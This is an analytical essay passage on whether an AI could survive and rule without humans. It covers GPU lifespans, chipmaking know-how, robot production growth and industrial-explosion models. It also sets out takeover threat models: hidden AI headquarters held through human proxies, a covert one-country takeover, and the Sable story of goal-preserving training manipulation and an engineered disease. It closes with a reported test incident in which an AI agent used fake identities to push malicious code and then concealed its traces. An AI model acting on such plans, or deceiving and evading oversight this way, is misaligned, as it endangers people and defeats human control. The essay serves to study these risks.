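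The table also shows a tension in the critic's position. If restarting robot production took 300 years, the AI would have few or no chips left by then, even on the generous assumption. A slow and painful rebuild is therefore possible only if it takes decades.

Nobody knows which mean life is closer to the truth, because large AI data centres haven't existed for long enough. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained one of its AIs, has some of the best data. About 16,000 GPUs worked together for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, nearly eight a day. GPU problems caused about 246 of them (58.7%). At that rate, roughly 10% of the GPUs would have a problem each year, close to the 9% failure rate that AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025) attributes to Meta. If every problem had permanently disabled a GPU, the mean life would be about 10 years. It is probably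 longer, since a GPU that interrupts a job may work again after a restart.

Records from an older supercomputer called Titan show how much the lifespan of AI chips can depend on care. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020), in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, analysed its 18,688 GPUs and found that reliability depended strongly on how well heat escaped. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the same records to put the average time before failure at only about 2.8 years, although many replacement chips lasted longer. But Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, found that in the best-cooled part of the machine, more than 95% of the GPUs still worked after three years. After six years, more than 90% still worked in the coolest positions and more than 60% in the warmest. Goedecke also cites Google's statement that some of its AI chips have run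 at full load for eight years.

Some of the shorter estimates of chip lifespan in the press also measure how long companies keep chips rather than how long the chips work. Companies often replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. If everyone were dead, nobody would be releasing better chips, so old ones would be worth running until they broke.

A mean life of 20 years therefore seems possible with careful cooling, but it is well beyond what anyone has demonstrated. Assuming that chips fail at random also overstates the AI's chances. Titan's GPUs began failing in 2016 because silver sulfide was corroding a resistor on their circuit boards, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran the supercomputer. A shared defect like that can destroy much of a fleet within a few years, after a long period with no visible problems. The AI could keep most of its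 chips switched off as spares, which would protect them from heat and use but might not stop corrosion. The chips also need memory, cables, pumps and power supplies that still work.

### Relearning how to make chips

Lee considered how long the AI might need by imagining that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thought the rest of humanity could well take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as which settings one particular machine needs to avoid one particular fault.

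Cotra replied that automating this work is profitable, so companies may already have trained AIs to do it before anything goes wrong. Cotra added that AIs may also become good enough at learning in general to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Relying on trial and error would be riskier for an AI, since it would use up machines and materials that the AI couldn't easily replace.

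China's attempt to copy the most advanced chipmaking machines is the closest thing to a real experiment. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, has mastered extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuits. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips came in 2019. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), former ASML engineers used parts salvaged from older machines to complete a Chinese prototype in early 2025, about six years after the government began recruiting experts from abroad. People familiar with the project told Reuters that copying the technology would have been nearly impossible without these engineers' knowledge.

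The machine produced the right kind of light, but James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that it still hadn't made any working chips in August 2026. The official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. China has done better with the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. It had started mass-producing an advanced type by July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), but James puts output at five machines a year, against ASML's 130.

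If the Chinese project makes chips in 2030, it will have taken thousands of engineers about 11 years, with the rest of the world's industry still running. An AI alone on Earth could use ASML's own machines instead of having to copy them, which would be a big advantage. But it couldn't hire ASML's veterans or order new mirrors, which take months to make, from the German company that supplies them. If the AI needed a million chips to do the work, an 11-year programme would finish just in time with an average chip life of 6 years, but a 30-year programme would need an average of about 13.

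Byrnes argued that the existing supply chain is so complicated because people have optimised it for cost, and that a minimal one could be much simpler. One simpler option might be electron-beam lithography, which draws a circuit with a beam of electrons instead of printing it all at once with light. It can produce finer detail than EUV, and the machines are far easier to build, but they are extremely slow. No company would fill square kilometres of warehouses with millions of them to make up for the slowness, but an AI with no competitors might. It could also settle for older, cruder chips, if its software could run on them. But drawing the pattern is only one step in making a chip, and every other step needs its own pure materials and working equipment. It is also unclear how an AI that starts with a few robots would get millions of machines.

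*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* avoids much of this by changing the order of events. In Turchin's scenario, the AI secretly takes over one country through human puppets, has robots build more robots there, and attacks everyone else only once this industry can run without people. Turchin expects chip factories to be the main difficulty but suggests the whole build might take around a year. Nothing in the history of chipmaking supports such a short time. The order of events is much more plausible, because the AI would keep its human experts until it had learned what they know.

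AIs might also acquire the unwritten knowledge without planning to. In the Chinese project, about 100 recent graduates take lithography machines apart and put them back together while a camera films each desk. Companies that want to automate skilled work will make many similar recordings. The need for know-how is therefore a strong barrier to an AI that attacks soon, but it weakens each year that people train AIs to do these jobs.

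### Which AIs would attack anyway?

Everything so far assumes that the AI cares whether it survives. AI Impacts concedes that its argument doesn't apply to an AI without long-term goals, but adds that such an AI would have less reason to kill everyone, since the usual reason for seizing power is to use it later. It would still have a reason if someone had deliberately given it the goal of killing everyone, and AI Impacts notes that some people commit murder and then suicide.

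An AI might also fail to think ahead. A reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent that somebody set up in 2023 with instructions to destroy humanity. The successor plays the part of an evil AI and seizes a large share of the world's computing, communications and power, with terrible results for people. Later it needs maintenance, and nobody is left to do it. This AI is capable enough to do great harm but not to avoid harming itself, which describes a moderately capable AI rather well. The reader thought such a system might appear sooner than one that could take over competently.

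Sotala thought an AI that expects people to shut it down might attack even with little hope of rebuilding. Suppose it has a 5% chance of outlasting humanity if it attacks now, and an 80% chance if it waits ten years for better robots. Waiting is the better choice if it has more than about a 6% chance of still being around in ten years with its goals intact. But a model whose owners are about to replace it might put its chances well below 6%.

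Even a desperate AI would be short of robots and know-how. To keep hunting the survivors of a plague after the grid failed, it would need solar panels, spare chips and many working robots in place before it attacked.

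## How soon could robots and factories run without people?

In the classic scenario, nanotechnology takes over people's physical work within days. Ordinary robots and factories might also take it over, but that would take years or decades, and forecasters disagree widely about how long.

In their conversation, Cotra and Lee disagreed about when there will be a self-sufficient AI population, one that could sustain itself and grow if all humans died. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not exist within 10 years. Lee puts the chance below 10% even within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

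The two forecasts are partly about different AIs. Cotra said hers depends on big increases in overall AI intelligence and on people automating physical and mental work at the same time. She also allows for a second path, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory research until they have tiny self-copying machines, and she finds it hard to give that path a very low probability. A moderately capable AI would have neither the extra intelligence nor the tiny machines, so Cotra's odds for it should be lower than the ones she gave, though she didn't say by how much.

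### Brains or bodies?

Companies already build humanoid robots by the thousand, but the robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects that software limits them more than hardware, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. If so, better software could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the hardware falls short too, especially the hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can grip something firmly enough to lift it without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that robots lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so there is no touch data to train them on. Others reply that different sensors could make up for this, as lidar does for the weaknesses of cameras in self-driving cars.

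Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, agrees with Cotra. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he points out that people have done skilled work through crude machines for decades. They have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. If a person can do a job through a simple gripper, the gripper doesn't prevent an AI from doing it. This is good evidence about particular jobs but weaker evidence about a whole economy, because remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't go. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after the world's machines were redesigned with bigger knobs.

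The software that controls robots is improving. Large language models now run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, according to Binder. Other systems, trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control, can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. These abilities give some support to Binder's claim that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot.

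But a factory also needs its robots to be fast and reliable. A robot that handled 1,000 parts a day and got 99% of them right would get about 10 wrong each day, and somebody would have to deal with them. In Chinese factories, humanoids are still "only half as efficient as humans", according to an assessment quoted by MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

### Why working machines spread slowly

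Lee bases his long timeline mostly on how slowly he has seen working robots spread. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch to people at four miles an hour. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he guesses that making them reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, that they still need people to maintain them, and that the business wasn't very profitable.

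Self-driving cars were slow to arrive for a different reason. Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Waymo's cars now basically work, but Lee expects the company will need years more to build enough of them and get permission to run them.

Automating a chip factory would make more money than automating lunch delivery. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and Cotra expects this to push firms to automate chip production. Lee wasn't sure that a lack of workers is what limits the factories. He expected that machines already do most of the routine work there, with people on hand to fix them.

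Repair also matters for the robots themselves. A human body heals and can work for decades, but a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour does about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. If it broke beyond repair after one week, it would have done only $5,000 of work. If it lasted a year at half a person's speed, it would earn back more than four times its price, before the cost of power and computing. So robots could be worth building long before they were as durable as people, but they would have to last much longer than a week.

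### From thousands of robots to 100 million

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Steady doubling gives a similar estimate. If companies made 10,000 humanoids in one year and doubled their output every year, they would reach 100 million a year, a 10,000-fold increase, in about 13 years. Lee could accept that growth rate and still expect a long wait, because he thinks the right prototype doesn't exist yet.

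Production of humanoid robots has already passed 10,000 a year. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 in the first half of the year. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted over 16,000 in the third quarter, a rate of over 64,000 a year.

Forecasts of growth vary more than the counts. Denain and Rivière (2026) found in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that humanoid production doubled every six months from 2022 to 2025, while production of robotic arms doubled only every 98 months. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives forecasts of 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, or growth of about 70% a year.

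| Growth in yearly output | Years to 100 million a year, from 10,000 | From 64,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling every 6 months (recent humanoid trend) | 7 | 5 |
| Doubling every year | 13 | 11 |
| 70% a year (forecast for 2026–2030) | 17 | 14 |
| Doubling every 2 years | 27 | 21 |
| Doubling every 98 months (robotic arms) | 109 | 87 |

The growth rate matters far more than the starting point. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts growth of nearly 95% a year, to 510,000 humanoids in 2030. The research firm Omdia thinks output could pass a million a year by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026). Growth may already be slowing a little, since Counterpoint projects a 210% increase from 2025 to 2026, or a doubling about every seven months.

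Counts of humanoid robots are unreliable. For the first half of 2026, TechNode gives 19,100 worldwide, while *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry report that found more than 40,000 in China alone. But starting with twice as many robots reduces the number of doublings needed by only one.

What the robots are used for matters more. More than 60% of those in Counterpoint's count went to entertainment, performances, research or data collection. Only 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses and logistics, together about 4,000 robots in six months. Production of robots bought for industrial work is still a little under 10,000 a year. Denain and Rivière also distrust the humanoid trend, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more.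 These robots do inspection and security work, and their production doubles every 10 months.

They also found that the first component to run out would be the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. At current output, the world's suppliers could support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if they sold to nobody else. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers each, which could reduce the number of robots that can be built.

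If robots suddenly became useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to soar, Denain and Rivière think companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries.

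Repairs affect these totals too. If annual robot production doubled every year until it reached 100 million, and no robot ever broke, there would be nearly 200 million robots. If each robot instead lasted a week, fewer than 2 million would be working at any time.

### Factories that build factories

These forecasts mostly leave out robots that build more robots. Binder calculated how fast an economy could grow if AI could do any human job and machines did all the work, without superintelligence or any other new technology. At present, people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without workers to staff them. An economy that could build robots to staff them could put nearly all its output into growth.

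The method is easiest to see with a single industry. Let *a* be the value of the materials and services it uses up per dollar of output, *d* the value of the equipment it wears out, and *k* the value of the equipment it has to own. If it reinvests everything left over, it grows at the rate

g = (1 − a − d) / k

and doubles every (ln 2)/g years. Suppose a dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of inputs, wears out 5 cents of equipment and requires 75 cents of factories and machines. The remaining 45 cents buys new equipment, so g is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6 a year, and output doubles in about 14 months.

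Binder's technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, does this for 398 industries at once, with two more added to build robots and run data centres. The equation becomes

(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here *x* lists how much each industry produces, and the tables *A*, *D* and *B* correspond to *a*, *d* and *k*. *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged. The solution is the mix of industries that can grow together at the fastest steady rate. That mix includes far more machinery and metal production, and far fewer consumer goods, than today's economy.

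The tables come from US government data, mostly for 2017, on what each industry buys from the others and what equipment it owns. Binder then adds the cost of replacing the workers. A $30,000 robot body working around the clock replaces about four full-time employees. A server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130. The figure of 130 depends on the assumption that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, which could be 100 times too high or too low.

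The main results also assume that mining needs twice as much equipment as now, that new machines take a month to become useful, and that materials for buildings are tied up for an average of six months.

| | Factories at an emergency pace | Factories running all 168 hours of the week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything reinvested | Doubles in 1.2 years | 9 months |
| Some output consumed | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

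More expensive robots and computing wouldn't slow growth much. If both were ten times as expensive, the doubling time would still be just over two years, even at today's factory hours, before allowing for mining and delays. Running out of resources wouldn't slow growth much either. Growing the economy fourfold would largely exhaust the world's oil, but an economy running on electricity could still double in closer to two years than one.

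One reader of the technical account asked who would buy all these goods, since people want only a limited amount and would presumably limit production while they were in control. Another answered that countries might use the output for an arms race. The top row of the table would be most realistic in an economy that no longer had people to supply.

### How much depends on full automation?

The calculation shows what would follow from full automation, but not whether or when it will happen. Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder replies that they are in effect predicting that AI won't automate everything, and concedes that they may be right. So Binder and Lee could both be correct. Robots as good as human workers might take 40 years to arrive, and the economy could then double every year.

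Growth would also start slowly, because few of the necessary robots and automated factories exist yet. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models this by having the existing economy invest a share *s* of its yearly output in an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If it takes capital worth *c* years of output to match the existing economy, total output first doubles after

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/s)

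years. Suppose g is 0.59, the rate that gives a doubling in 1.2 years, and c is 2. Investing 10% of output gives a first doubling after 4.3 years. Investing 20% brings that down to 3.3 years, and investing 5% raises it to 5.4. Even a very large investment would therefore save only a year or so.

Binder expects robot production to go from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years of such an AI arriving. Denain and Rivière thought that making even 15 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would take unusual luck. The estimates aren't directly comparable, because Denain and Rivière assumed that human managers and workers would run the factories, and Binder also counts robots that aren't humanoid. But a few years still looks optimistic for the first stage, when people would have to build most of the machines.

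Another reader thought that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck. Binder answered that chips make up only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long delivery times by building a bigger chip industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* shows that a single slow industry could still limit growth, because such an economy can't grow faster than its slowest essential industry can reproduce its own equipment. If chipmaking equipment took four years to replace everything that went into it, the growth rate could be no higher than 0.25 a year, or a doubling every 2.8 years. Binder admitted to not having studied chips in detail, and said that the tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

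The bigger problem for an AI that wants to survive alone is the work machines still can't do. If everyone died, nobody would do that work, and any production that depended on it would stop. While people are alive, Binder argues, it would hardly slow growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. Lee similarly expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest, for example in a particular mine in Chile or at the top of a telephone pole. An industrial explosion could therefore be well under way while AIs were still unable to survive without people.

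Other estimates that also assume full automation give similar growth rates. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, note that the world's robot population last took six years to double, and tentatively estimate that robots able to build more robots could double in about one year with current physical technology. They also think that AI could raise physical output about tenfold before robots reach that stage, by directing human workers and running organisations better. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lowers Binder's doubling time to between four and eight months by allowing the economy to switch to production methods better suited to robots, including some from earlier decades. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all assume, without testing it, that machines can do all the work.

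### Would it need new inventions?

Binder says an industrial explosion needs no new science or technology, but the calculation begins after somebody has done the research needed to create AI and robot workers. Whether a moderately capable AI could create those workers depends on what is still missing. Better hands, longer-lasting motors and more reliable software might need only ordinary engineering.

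Lee suspects that the missing piece may be harder. Aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch. Likewise, steel and plastic might never match a human hand, which heals itself, and a replacement might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Cotra thinks AIs might become self-sufficient through such biologically inspired technology before they had enough ordinary robots. That technology would be much closer to nanotechnology than to improved conventional machinery.

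Even without such an invention, an automated economy wouldn't use 2017 methods for long. Binder expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings, and their inventions would transform production again. Forethought guesses in *The Industrial Explosion* that robot technology becomes twice as efficient every one to four years, a slower pace than that of the algorithms behind AI. At a doubling every two years, robots would be 32 times as efficient after a decade. An AI that began with existing technology would therefore go beyond it gradually, through years of research and construction. People would have much longer to notice than in the nanotechnology scenario, but the machines could end up far beyond anything that exists now.

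Cotra has also described what might come after bare self-sufficiency. She calls machines "adequate" in an industry when they can keep some production going without people, however badly. They reach "parity" when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. Chess programs have reached supremacy, since a human partner can only agree with the program or make its play worse. Farm machines aren't adequate, because they would stand idle if people stopped working.

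Cotra thinks that if AIs reached supremacy across the whole chain that produces AI, from mines to chip factories, people would be worse than useless at any physical task with a measurable result. She thinks every country would by then depend on a fully automated military, and AIs could easily take over if they wanted to. But she expects AIs to reach this point by first becoming better than people at AI research and then learning physical skills from far less data than current systems need. Those abilities are well beyond moderate, and AIs at about the human level might have to learn each trade separately and might surpass people in some long before others.

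To survive without people, AIs would only need to run robots and factories adequately, and people might not notice when AIs reached that point. While human workers are still useful, no company has a reason to send them all home just to test whether the machines could keep operating without them, even poorly.

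## Could an AI rule through people instead of replacing them?

An AI that can't run power stations could try to control the people who do. It would need far fewer robots this way, at least at first, and hiring, flattering, deceiving and threatening people requires only human-level ability.

### A headquarters in somebody else's name

In the appendix to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky considers how AIs could stop people from switching them off. Most of their servers would be in a few places, so if everyone realised that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down those places. The AIs would therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers, do research and build robots or weapons without interference.

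The simplest way for AIs to get a headquarters is to have people own it. The AIs could give human allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and the allies would rent servers and buy land. Everything would officially belong to humans, so the authorities might see nothing unusual. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit allies by deception or blackmail, or by honestly telling them that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better. AIs might also turn a company's data centre into their headquarters while appearing to work hard for the company. Or they could threaten a political leader or make a deal with a government.

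The headquarters would earn money and expand. Eventually it might have enough weapons and human friends that people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Outsiders might see that the AIs wanted autonomy and were doing some unethical things, but not how dangerous they were. When the AIs attacked, other AIs around the world could join in. People could shut down any AIs they caught, but would then struggle to get useful work out of their own servers and robots.

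Keeping human allies is harder for an AI than acquiring property through them, because an ally who legally owns a building can sell it or go to the police, and the AI has almost no way to sue. It could pay its allies in instalments and divide its property among many owners, but each additional owner is another person who might expose it.

The weakest step is turning an unnoticed site into one that nobody dares attack. A warehouse full of servers lacks the borders, army and (usually) allies that a small country has, and the electricity company can cut it off. The AI would need weapons to prevent that, but building them would be likely to attract the police. A dangerous disease might deter an attack and would fit in a warehouse, but threatening to release it would make enemies of everyone and still wouldn't let the AI govern anybody. The site would be much safer if a government protected it.

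### One country first

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Turchin describes an AI that would have that protection, because it takes over one country before it builds robots and attacks everyone else. It might gain power by advising a politician who wins an election, running a system of electronic government or staging a military coup. Turchin thinks armed forces are unlikely to put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons, because they are very cautious and afraid of hacking. But an AI that controlled the government would get the weapons anyway.

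Turchin argues that an AI able to take over one country could not easily take over all of them the same way, because countries have different systems of government. It might rule North Korea as a secret adviser but would need an elected puppet in the United States, and it would find such different plots difficult to synchronise. It would also have to stay hidden behind its puppets, since nobody would be happy about an AI takeover. Meanwhile, other AIs might take over other countries.

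The next step would be to build the robots, many of which would probably be humanoid because they would have to operate machines designed for people. Turchin expects the AI to build underground for secrecy, where it could not use solar power. The final attack would combine engineered diseases, nuclear strikes on anything that could retaliate, and drones to pursue the survivors.

The weakest step is building the industry. Turchin says it must grow to a size comparable to the world economy, suggests that this might take around a year, and admits that hiding it could be difficult. A country with 2% of the world's output would have to grow 50-fold, or between five and six doublings. Binder calculated that a fully automated economy that reinvests everything would double every 9 months to 1.2 years. At that rate, the country would need about four to seven years, and even a country with a quarter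 of the world's output would need at least 18 months.

The AI might not have to hide the factories, though. Governments want robot industries, and a country that built one quickly would look like an economic success. Its neighbours might be alarmed, but they would be more likely to build their own factories than to start a war. The AI would only have to hide that it was in charge, which is easier than hiding a huge number of factories.

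But that secret, which the puppet would also know, would have to last for years. A president who stopped taking the AI's advice would still be president, with an army and a police force made up of people. The AI could threaten to expose its puppet, but doing so would expose the AI too. The AI would be much safer if many officials depended on it, so that no single one could get rid of it.

### The Sable story

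Yudkowsky and Soares tell a more detailed story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which people come to depend on an AI called Sable. The book's online *Resources for Part II* explains that the story isn't a prediction. Each step in such a plot may seem plausible, but after a few steps the whole sequence is very unlikely. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance of working have about an 11% chance of all working. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that many different paths lead to the same result, and they often give Sable several ways to take a step.

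SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarises the plot. A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable and has it work overnight on mathematical problems. Sable arranges its thoughts so that the next round of training will build its plans into later versions. Once customers start using Sable, its instances coordinate to steal a copy of the model and get it 2,000 chips of its own to run on.

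Sable then tries to improve itself and runs into the problem Salib described. More training would change its goals, and it isn't clever enough to redesign itself by hand, so it gains influence in other ways. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which quotes the book at length, confirms that Sable's instances break into Galvanic and overwrite a smaller public model, Sable-mini, with a version they have chosen. Sable also makes specialised versions that are smarter than itself in one narrow field but "lobotomized so as to follow orders". This gets around Salib's problem, because a specialist that can only obey isn't much of a rival.

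Over the next few months, Sable befriends lonely people, does freelance work that it gets by faking video in job interviews, and gives sophisticated tools to criminals. A human intermediary sets up robots for it in a remote barn. It sabotages rival AI projects, but can't reach some military laboratories that are cut off from the internet. It still needs human industry, so it looks for a way to weaken people without destroying the infrastructure that keeps it running.

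Sable-mini settles on a disease that lets it choose whom to save. The infection seems mild but causes cancer about a month later, and Sable-mini can design a treatment for each patient. People devote every GPU in the world to running Sable-mini, and researchers make it twice as efficient. Six months after the outbreak, 10% of humanity is dead, and the shortage of workers has ended all resistance to automation. The cancers later return, and factories build humanoid robots to replace the people who die.

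Sable becomes superintelligent three years after it leaves the laboratory, when it understands its own mind well enough to improve itself without changing its goals. It develops nanotechnology about a week after it starts experimenting. On the book's website, in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe this last chapter as a superintelligence pushing technology to the limits of physical possibility. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they say they deliberately made the earlier part slow and easy to follow, although they think it entirely plausible that Sable could have gone straight to superintelligence.

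In the story, the takeover comes before the superintelligence. By the start of the last chapter, people already depend on Sable for their medicine and much of their labour. Even if Sable never got smarter, it could let them die once robots could do everything. The story needs superintelligence for the nanotechnology and the rapid transformation of the planet, but not for people to lose control.

But designing the disease may already require more than moderate ability. It has to kill slowly enough for people to keep working, and be treatable only by Sable. No known disease meets both conditions, and designing one would take a biologist far better than any alive. An ordinary plague wouldn't do, because Sable would have no way to save the workers it needed. The plot also relies on nobody else having an AI that could find the cure. If several companies had models about as good as Sable, people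 could ask one of the others.

The robots also arrive too quickly. If the world has about 5 billion people of working age, losing 10% would remove about 500 million. Binder calculated that a robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time employees, so replacing them all would take about 125 million robots. Making that many would take more than 12 years even at 10 million a year, the highest rate Denain and Rivière thought plausible by the end of 2030. Sable wouldn't have to replace every worker, because there would be fewer people to supply, but the two or so years in the story still look far too short.

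Sable also has two advantages over current AIs. It learns continuously, and all its chips work as a single mind, which the book compares to 200,000 brains sharing memories. AI in Context, a video series from 80,000 Hours, retold the story with separate copies, which are more like current models. Its makers concluded that a dangerous AI might not need any major breakthrough in design. That seems right for the escape and the hacking, but separate copies would find it harder to sustain a plan this large for three years.

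### How many workers would an AI need?

The number of people an AI has to keep alive and working affects all of these plans. Cotra and Lee discussed an AI civilisation in which people do only the physical tasks that robots can't. These workers would wear head cameras and the AI would instruct them through earpieces, so they wouldn't need to be experts. Cotra wondered whether a thousand of them might be enough. Lee thought AIs could run a whole society this way at least a decade before robots could replace everyone, though he hoped people wouldn't accept it.

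But Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra clarified that she was imagining millions of robots, with people needed only for a few leftover tasks. Lee answered that those tasks are scattered around the world, so the workers couldn't all live in one place. He also pointed out that if a thousand people were enough, the AI could manage with poor robots that broke down every week by repairing them repeatedly.

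Cotra argued that the number of people an AI needs matters a great deal, because an AI that needs only thousands or hundreds could get by with a small group whom it had coerced or who wanted to help. The table shows how rare willing helpers could be and still be numerous enough if the AI could recruit from all 8.2 billion people in the world.

| Workers needed | Share of people who must be willing | If too few are willing |
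| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8.2 million | It could hold them at one guarded site |
| 100,000 | 1 in 82,000 | It would have to control a town or small city |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,200 | It would have to control a large city or several industrial regions |
| 50 million | 1 in 164 | It would have to govern a large country, or parts of many |

An AI that had turned against humanity could plausibly get one person in 8 million to work for it. Some would do it for money or safety, and a few would agree with it. Recruiting one in 164 would be much harder, especially as they would have to live near the right mines and power stations. To control that many people, the AI would need police, courts and some reason for people to obey, as governments do.

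Needing a large number of workers doesn't make coercion impossible, since dictators have ruled populations of tens of millions. An AI would have one advantage over them, because it could assign a copy of itself to watch each worker. Li and Bye estimate that there could soon be enough chips for that. But a copy watching through a camera can't arrest anyone, so the AI would have to rely on human guards, who might change sides, or on armed robots.

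The workers would also have power over the AI. If tens of millions of people stopped work together, they could shut it down. An AI that read all their messages might prevent them from organising, but it couldn't kill many of them without hurting itself. If it needed only a thousand people, it could replace anyone who refused, but each of them would be very hard to replace if it had killed everyone else.

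Whether a small group of captives could keep AIs running therefore depends on the timing. Cotra guesses that AIs today need tens of millions of people, which would rule this out for now. If Lee is right, they will need millions until robots are nearly good enough to replace everyone, so the period when a few thousand workers would be enough might be short.

### Can AIs get people to do what they want?

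All these plans require an AI to influence people. Some evidence of AIs trying to do this comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, software that the public can inspect and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity.

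The maintainer refused. By then AISI's staff had noticed unusual traffic leaving their systems, and they stopped all the tests within about an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm, but they wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and had depended on people being vigilant.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It had neither asked the agents to deceive people nor told them not to. In some runs, AISI had set up the instructions wrongly, so the challenge appeared impossible to solve within the agent's limits. But some agents broke the limits even when they had everything they needed. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting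 incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35.

The agent may have thought that the people weren't real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes it reasoning that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real", but it still seems to have treated the developers as part of the test. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the test. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Some models from other companies behaved similarly. So a mistaken belief that the people were simulated explains only part of the behaviour.

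The incident is better evidence that AIs might try to manipulate people than that they would succeed. Mythos 5 invented the fake identities without being told to and kept up the deception when challenged, and Karnofsky's AIs would have to do both. But it failed to persuade one software developer to approve one change, while an AI that rules through people has to keep many of them cooperating for years.

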